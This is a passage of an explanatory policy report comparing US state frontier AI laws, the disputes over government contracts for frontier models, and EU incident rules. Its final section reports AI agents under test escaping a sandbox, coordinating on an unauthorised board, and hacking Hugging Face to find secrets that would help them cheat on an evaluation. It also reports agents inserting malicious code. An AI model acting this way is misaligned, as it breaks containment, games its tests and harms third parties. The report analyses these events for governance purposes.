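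SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but does not exempt them from the act. A university that trained a frontier model on the cluster would still have to comply. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) notes that the CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

### New York exempts universities

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments align the act closely with SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027.

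The final text of New York's act, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* (2026), has a research exemption that California lacks. The act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, without limiting that exemption to particular activities.

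The university exemption depends on both the institution and the work. A professor at a New York university is exempt when training a frontier model to study how it reasons, but an independent non-profit laboratory that runs the same experiment is not. A company's research unit is not exempt either, even if it publishes everything. If a university sells access to its model, the sales would be hard to classify as academic research. If a university and a company train a model together, the exemption covers the university's research but does not mention the company.

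This approach avoids much of the EU's difficulty over the meaning of "scientific", because a company cannot qualify by calling its product development science. But it treats the same experiment differently depending on who runs it. The phrase "regarding artificial intelligence models" is also somewhat unclear. It plainly covers a study of a model's weaknesses, but may not cover a historian using a university's own frontier model to read old letters.

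New York's RAISE Act uses two of California's three methods for government work. The statute published by the New York State Senate excludes lawful federal activity from what counts as catastrophic risk, and it allows developers to redact published documents to protect US national security. Its section on exceptions has no clause for federal contracts, so a developer whose contract forbids a report that New York requires would have to redact the report or argue that federal law overrides the duty.

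If a federal agency modifies a model, the developer may not know what the agency changed. Governor Hochul addressed this in her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes. When an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This helps the developer report honestly but gives New York no way to get the missing facts from the agency.

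New York's amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The department could use that power to settle some of the questions California leaves to developers, such as how much a government version of a model must differ from the commercial one before it needs its own report.

Some duties in New York apply even to models that are kept private. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. A laboratory that relied on the EU's pre-market exemption in Dublin would still need to file one if it trained the same model in New York and its revenue exceeded the threshold.

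### Illinois exempts by definition

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft (2026), a technology supplier to government agencies. The act takes effect in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to adopt frameworks and arrange independent audits. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no exemption for universities and no clause for federal contracts.

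Its definition of "deploy" exempts slightly more research than California's. A developer can share a frontier model without publishing a transparency report if the primary purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating" it. The addition of "researching" helps academics who want to study a model without testing its safety or performance, for instance to learn how it represents grammar. It does not obviously help those who want to use the model to research something else, because the research must be about the model.

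SB 315 also restores SB 1047's definition of a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. A federal laboratory that trains its own frontier model is therefore not a frontier developer in Illinois. The same definition may exempt a state university but not a private one, even if both do the same research, because a state university can argue that it is part of the government. California's SB 53 does not itself define "person", so the status of a public university there is less certain.

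A company that supplies a government agency gets no comparable protection. Like California, Illinois excludes lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk and allows redaction for national security, but it also requires developers to give an outside auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect national security, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor can therefore judge whether a redaction was justified, although a developer would probably have to withhold classified information from an auditor without a security clearance.

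| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Academic research | No exemption | Universities and colleges in New York exempt for research on AI models | No exemption |
| Conflict with a federal contract | Act gives way to the extent of a strict conflict | No clause among the exceptions | No clause |
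| Lawful federal activity | Not a catastrophic risk | Not a catastrophic risk | Not a catastrophic risk |
| Redaction for US national security | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but an auditor can see the full text |

A developer that operates in all three states will have to plan for the strictest treatment of each project. If Heron's makers sign a contract that forbids them to tell any state about the agency's version, section 5(d) helps them in California. Illinois requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and has no equivalent clause, so they would have to rely on federal law for a defence. Illinois can penalise a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

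### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress has considered a broad restriction on state AI laws. A compromise version would have largely stopped states from enforcing AI-specific rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, as MultiState reported.

The Trump administration then tried other methods. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to limit certain AI funding to states whose rules might make the money less effective, according to Goodwin. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that he considered burdensome. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to Alston & Bird. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down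 or Congress to replace it. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) describe its push for comprehensive federal legislation to replace the separate state laws.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules on incident reporting that are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow those rules instead. This could suit a supplier of classified models, which might be able to report incidents to a federal body cleared to receive the details. But the federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, so an ordinary contract-reporting requirement might not qualify.

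Illinois lets a developer follow designated federal rules in place of all its state duties, but only if those rules also require independent audits. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes that a developer that breaks the designated federal rules also violates Illinois law. The state's Attorney General could therefore enforce federal requirements even if the federal government chose not to, unless Congress took that power away.

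## Governments buy their own versions of frontier models, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has supplied its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national-security customers. Google, OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral also have defence agreements. Frontier AI rules barely apply to these sales, so the limits on how a government may use its models come mainly from the contract. In 2026 Anthropic and the department went to court after failing to agree on those limits.

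### What the developers changed

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refused less often when working with classified material and were better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at languages important to national security and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic said it had put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, describes the safeguards on public Claude and Claude Gov. Public Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes its behaviour, automatic safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the automatic layer only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot intervene.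 Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Those two prohibitions were promises by the customer. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. To change anything, it has to train and supply a new model.

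In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, which shows why an agency might want its own version. Anthropic then worked with the CDC and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Much less is publicly known about how far Claude Gov differs from the public models, including how much extra training it received and how it performs on tests of dangerous capabilities now that it refuses less. These facts would help determine whether Claude Gov is a "substantially modified" model that needs its own report in California.

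In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI said it would offer custom models for national security on a limited basis, and xAI offered them under the name Grok for Government. Neither company explained in any detail what it would change. Google's main offer, Gemini for Government, dealt with where the model runs and who can see the data. In December 2025 the Pentagon made it the first model on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and Google said it would not train its public models on the Pentagon's data. The developer's existing risk assessments should mostly apply to a public model moved to a secure government cloud, because the model itself is unchanged, but a retrained model may need new ones.

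OpenAI announced a further agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, hours after the department broke with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. Amodei was writing about a rival on the day he lost a customer to it, so the memo is weak evidence of what the layer does.

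The closest European arrangement is the framework agreement with Mistral that the French armed forces ministry announced in January 2026. It gives the armed forces access to Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. It is unclear how much the military versions will differ from the public ones, or whether the agreement rules out any uses.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department of War told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract the department uses to buy AI.

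Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because, he told the department, Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the harm a mistake could cause. His objection to surveillance was partly legal. He argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an agency can lawfully buy many kinds of commercial records, and a capable model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Amodei refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because US law permits some of the surveillance he wanted to prevent.

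Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But it rejected a supplier's right to decide. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief and main negotiator, said Anthropic had asked the department in December to call in real time whenever it wanted an exception to a restriction. A commander can't reasonably wait for a company's answer during an attack. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy, and Michael's account seems to describe an offer to relax that policy case by case.

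The distrust worsened because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the questioning as a sign that the company might disable its software. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

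Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The threats implied both that Claude was dangerous to the armed forces and that it was essential to them, and this contradiction counted against the department in court.

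### The government's measures

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

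The first, section 3252, lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" might do so or otherwise manipulate a product. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

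Negotiations continued after the designations. The day after Hegseth signed them, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government was soon discussing Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. The National Security Agency began using it, according to news reports in the court record.

### Two courts, two statutes

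Anthropic went to court in California to challenge the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. It challenged the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company due process.

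Her ruling also addressed the technical case against Anthropic. Michael had first warned that the company could change Claude or switch it off during an operation. The department later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Judge Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the department and its contractors test each new Claude model before using it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She concluded that Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and argued in public.

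The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company can "manipulate" a product under FASCSA without any bad motive, and that Anthropic does so whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. The majority found it irrelevant that Anthropic could not access models already in use, because the department will need new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On free speech, the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

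Both rulings can stand because they involve different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished Judge Lin's reasoning rather than rejecting it. Her injunction still protects Anthropic from the wider measures, but the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts.

The courts disagreed more sharply about whether Anthropic's limits were only written terms or were also built into the model. According to Judge Lin's findings, the two prohibitions existed only as written terms. Judge Katsas wrote, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system built on Claude might fail to engage when needed. The evidence for this was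 thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the CDC, which was using the public model and not Claude Gov. The worry about future versions is harder to dismiss, because tests before deployment would catch a model that refuses routine military work but perhaps not one that refuses only in a rare situation nobody thought to test.

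Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because FASCSA lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage", she read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts. On that reading, the statute would not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

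The majority's reading could affect every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Training a model to refuse to help design a pathogen is one way to reduce catastrophic risk under SB 53, but on this reading it also counts as manipulating how the model functions. The department would still have to show a risk to national security, and it has little reason to object to that refusal. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. A developer that wants federal business therefore has a reason to promise fewer safeguards for government versions in the framework it publishes in California.

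### Anthropic leaves the classified systems

Michael told reporters in September 2026 that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month. The 90% figure is the department's own, and Constantin does not report whether Michael was counting users, tasks or spending. Palantir, a defence software company, had moved its work on Maven, a military AI programme, off Anthropic months earlier. The department's figure suggests that other suppliers could replace most of what Claude did within about six months. OpenAI is a likely beneficiary.

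On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. In Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complains that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management applications". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), however, lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic allowed. Michael may have had the company's stricter public terms in mind. He also said that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses.

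In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November, and the FASCSA designation remained in force.

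### Contract terms in place of rules

The limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons came from Anthropic's usage policy, not from any frontier AI law, until the department refused to accept that policy. Anthropic could then decline the business, but it could not hold the department to the limits, because other developers were willing to supply it. Judge Lin stressed that the department may choose any AI supplier. Anthropic had accepted this and had repeatedly offered to help the department replace Claude. It sued over the penalties that followed when it refused to drop the limits.

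Supporters of the Pentagon think elected officials should settle such questions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported in April. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the armed forces cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good argument against letting a company set the limits, because its policy can change with its management or its need for revenue. It is a weaker argument for relying on current law alone, because Congress has not considered most of what these models can do.

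Constantin argues that the AI Act's military exclusion would leave a European developer in the same position with only its contract to rely on. Even if the Act's duties for general-purpose models still applied, they would not have helped Anthropic, because they don't limit what an army may do with a model. SB 53 doesn't limit this either.

Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the only remaining limits are those set by other law. Recital 24 of the AI Act likewise relies on public international law to limit exempt uses. That law can replace the rules that the exemptions remove only to the extent that it imposes similar limits.

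### The law of armed conflict and weapons reviews

The law of armed conflict applies to every army, whatever software it uses. Commanders must distinguish between military targets and civilians, must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and must take feasible precautions. Unlike any frontier AI rule, this law can make a particular use of a model a crime.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine, before using it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. All EU member states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but Pentagon policy also requires a legal review of new weapons.

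These reviews suit missiles better than language models. A model that selects targets probably needs review as part of a weapon, but one that summarises intercepted messages or plans fuel deliveries may not count as a weapon or a means of warfare. The state reviews its own purchase and need not publish the result. Reviewers ask whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully, not whether someone who stole the model could use it to build a pathogen. This body of law does not cover a state's surveillance of its own people in peacetime.

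### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's policy.

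The directive requires developers of a weapon to verify its software, test it in realistic conditions, and reduce the chance that a failure leads to an unintended attack. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use. Some defensive systems need no such approval, and the Deputy Secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber weapons, so a frontier model that breaks into an enemy's network without supervision needs no review under it, although cyberattacks are among the risks that worry frontier regulators most. The directive was in force during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, but it is department policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

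### The 2024 memorandum and what followed

President Biden's national-security memorandum of October 2024 came closest to a frontier rule for government AI. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers that volunteered to have their models tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses, such as taking people out of decisions about launching nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

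The memorandum's legal position has been weak since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it and told officials to review everything done under that order. The revocation did not automatically cancel the memorandum, but it is uncertain how far agencies still have to follow it. The civilian AI rules that the White House issued in April 2025 do not replace it, because they exclude national-security systems.

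Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 is the clearest sign of the Pentagon's current approach. The memorandum introduced the "any lawful use" requirement, and its passage on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The 2024 framework barred agencies from some lawful uses of AI, whereas Hegseth's clause stops suppliers from adding such limits.

### Procurement rules

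Procurement rules have the most direct effect on suppliers. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before receiving a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude had to pass separate security checks for use in government clouds. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the department also evaluate every new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these evaluations.

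California does not require such an outside test, so on this point a military customer may examine a model more closely than the frontier rules require. But the department decides what to test for, and it mainly wants to know whether the model is secure and does its job. Nothing in the court's account suggests that it checks whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The results also stay inside the government, so no independent body could see if the department ignored a bad one.

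Defence contractors have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect protected military data. This rule covers the theft of files from a supplier's network, and perhaps of a classified model, but not a model that behaves dangerously without a break-in.

European procurement is more fragmented. The European Defence Fund pays for military AI projects such as FaRADAI, an €18 million effort to build AI that works with little data. But a Commission spokesman told Besliu that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". No EU body tracks the systems after a project ends. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify pointed to shared European defence standards that could serve as a baseline, but each member state decides whether to adopt them.

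| Source of limits | Catastrophic risk | Outside evaluation | Incident reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for comparison | Large developers must assess and manage it | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far they used it | To the state, within 15 days or 24 hours | In force |
| Law of armed conflict and weapons reviews | Only whether a weapon can be used lawfully | None: the state reviews its own weapons | No duty to tell a civilian regulator | In force |
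| Directive 3000.09 | Unintended attacks by weapons, excluding cyber weapons | By officials inside the department | No duty to tell a civilian regulator | In force in early 2026; the department can change it |
| 2024 memorandum | Cyber, biological and chemical tests | By a government institute, if the developer agrees | Inside the government | Uncertain since January 2025 |
| US defence procurement rules | No general duty | By the department and cloud providers | Cyber incidents affecting military data, within 72 hours | In force |

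Suppose an army analyst uses Heron, the hypothetical frontier model, to locate an enemy command post. Heron gives the coordinates of a school, and an officer approves a strike that kills children. The army must investigate whether the officer took proper precautions. The rules on autonomous weapons do not apply, because a person ordered the attack. The contractor has no cyber incident to report, because no hacker was involved. SB 53 requires no report either, since a wrong answer is not a loss of control. Heron's developer and the other agencies that rely on the model may never learn of the error.

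## Incidents during testing put the research exemptions to use, 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs one of the largest platforms for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was already selling one of the models, but an unreleased research model played the larger part. Lawyers disagree about whether the company had to report the attack to a regulator.

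### The break-in and other incidents

OpenAI was running routine tests of how well its models could hack. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. It ran the tests in a "sandbox", an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. They got out of the sandbox and attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the models were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

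METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research non-profits, found that more than 1,000 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that more than 700 of them joined the attack. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* reports these figures and adds that the agents exposed credentials for four accounts on four services. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, and the research model, which OpenAI said had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

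OpenAI's report describes earlier incidents in which agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage of an internal software service in early July.

Other developers and evaluators had similar problems. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It adds that the public learned of some incidents from government evaluators, a group that includes the UK AI Security Institute.

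### Was this testing before release?

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act, the pre-market exemption, covers testing only until a model reaches the market or enters service. GPT-5.6 Sol was already released, so OpenAI can't easily rely on the exemption. The company could argue that it was testing a different version, because the one in the sandbox lacked the public version's safeguards, but this argument looks weak. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle includes whatever the provider does to it after release, and switching off a safeguard doesn't obviously create a new model.

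The research model is a harder case. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues on The Platform Law Blog that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the Act, so it may not cover incidents in controlled tests. He adds that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has limited application to an internal model that is not part of a regulated platform or search engine.

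Article 2(8) exempts testing "prior to" release, so its application is less clear if OpenAI never meant to sell the research model. The more natural reading is that such a model stays at the pre-release stage and the exemption still applies. A regulator could argue that the exemption covers only products intended for release. Even if it won this point, it would still have to show that the duties for models had begun, and those normally depend on placing the model on the market.

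In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) reads the Act more broadly, arguing that it may cover unreleased models. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI that creates new versions of itself, since developers often use such AI only internally.

Recital 97 is the best textual support for this position because it counts a model as on the market once it is part of a system in service. Pistillo points out that a frontier model needs tools, computing power and permissions before it can do useful research, so serious internal use almost always involves a system. Such use can last for months, as it did with GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it.

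But Pistillo's argument depends on the model being in use, and he reads Article 2(8) as exempting everything before a model's first deployment, internal or external. If OpenAI's staff were only evaluating the research model in July, it was exempt even on his reading. If staff in the EU were already using it for ordinary work, it was covered from the day they started, and a later test would not have suspended the Act. In that second case, the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) would apply only if OpenAI had built the model solely for science, which is difficult to claim for a model that also helps develop products.

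### Did the escape make it a real-world test?

The research exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI planned a simulated test, but its agents left the simulation and reached Hugging Face, where nobody had intended to test them. If the developer's plan determines whether a test counts as real-world, this one did not.

A court could instead look at the effects. The exception for real-world testing exists because outsiders bear the risk, and Hugging Face bore it here whether or not OpenAI intended that. But the Act's definition favours the first reading, because testing a system "for its intended purpose" implies that someone decided to hold a trial.

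The developer's plan is a weaker defence once the developer knows that its barriers do not hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. In its own report, OpenAI describes this more mildly as unexpected communication between agents. If Constantin is right, OpenAI would struggle to argue that its July tests were still safely simulated. Anthropic's tests are closer to real-world testing in one respect, because their environments had live internet access from the start, regardless of what Anthropic believed.

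Losing the exemption would have limited practical consequences. The Act's detailed rules on real-world testing, such as those on testing plans and consent, were written for high-risk systems like diagnostic tools, and a model taking a hacking test is not one. The developer would come under the Act, but it would not have to report anything unless its model also counted as being on the market.

### Was the incident reportable?

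Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty applies to GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol is on the EU market and carries systemic risk, which is very likely for one of OpenAI's most capable public models.

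The next question is whether the break-in was serious enough. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
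- serious harm to property or the environment.

There are no reports that the attack killed or injured anyone, and a platform for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. The attack more plausibly led to the other two results. If the agents obtained personal data, the incident may have involved a breach of data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Access to confidential files might also count as serious harm to property, although DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The voluntary Code of Practice supports a broad reading, because it sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

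Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a commentary for a training company, doubts that OpenAI had to report even this one. Bastians and Herbosch have the better case, mainly because the test included Sol, a released model. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes, so a released model can trigger the reporting duty without being the main attacker. Had OpenAI tested the research model alone, the same break-in could have happened, and the company would have had a reasonable argument that it did not have to report it to the AI Office.

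The table applies this analysis to four kinds of model, assuming in each case that the model escapes from a test and causes a serious incident.

| Model under test | Does Article 2(8) cover the test? | Must the developer report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Released in the EU, with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Unreleased, but intended for sale in the EU | Yes | Disputed: the Commission expects risk management from the start of training, but the exemption points the other way |
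| Internal-only, and staff are only testing it | Probably | Probably not |
| Internal-only, but staff in the EU already use it for product research | No, on Pistillo's reading | Yes on that reading; the company would argue that it never placed the model on the market |

A developer can therefore influence whether it has to report by choosing which models to test together. There is no sign that OpenAI chose its models with this in mind. A company that wanted to avoid the duty could test its unreleased models separately, although the duty could still apply if its staff were using them elsewhere in the business.

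### What the Commission learned and did

OpenAI told the Commission about the incident before publicly disclosing its own role, and Anthropic did the same with its incidents. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relays a Reuters report, describes these as voluntary briefings. A Commission official said that both companies would supply more information and that the Commission would then see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". Hennis, however, calls OpenAI's notice a serious incident report. The difference matters less for OpenAI because the Commission has made clear that filing such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company unsure of its duty can report first and dispute the legal question later.

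The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the July incidents. The duty to report had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for neglecting it. It can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's access to the market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He argued that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single penalty.

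The AI Office took on 38 more staff and opened new channels for complaints. Its public complaints tool does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, so a person worried about a laboratory's tests cannot use it to allege a breach of them. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider. The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful of these for an incident inside a laboratory, since outsiders may never hear of a test that went wrong.

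On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about models' safety and security, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests, but Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, so OpenAI may well be among them.

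These requests are legally binding, and a provider that answers incorrectly or incompletely can be fined. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can do this even before release. But the requests must relate to a provider's compliance with its duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI would have to answer questions about Sol, but it could object to questions about the research model by arguing that the Act imposed no duties for that model. The Commission could reply that it cannot understand what Sol did in July without knowing what the research model did.

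### Why California received no mandatory report

SB 53 has no exemption for company research, so OpenAI could not have claimed one in California on the ground that its research model was internal. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but because no one was killed or injured, the loss of control did not qualify.

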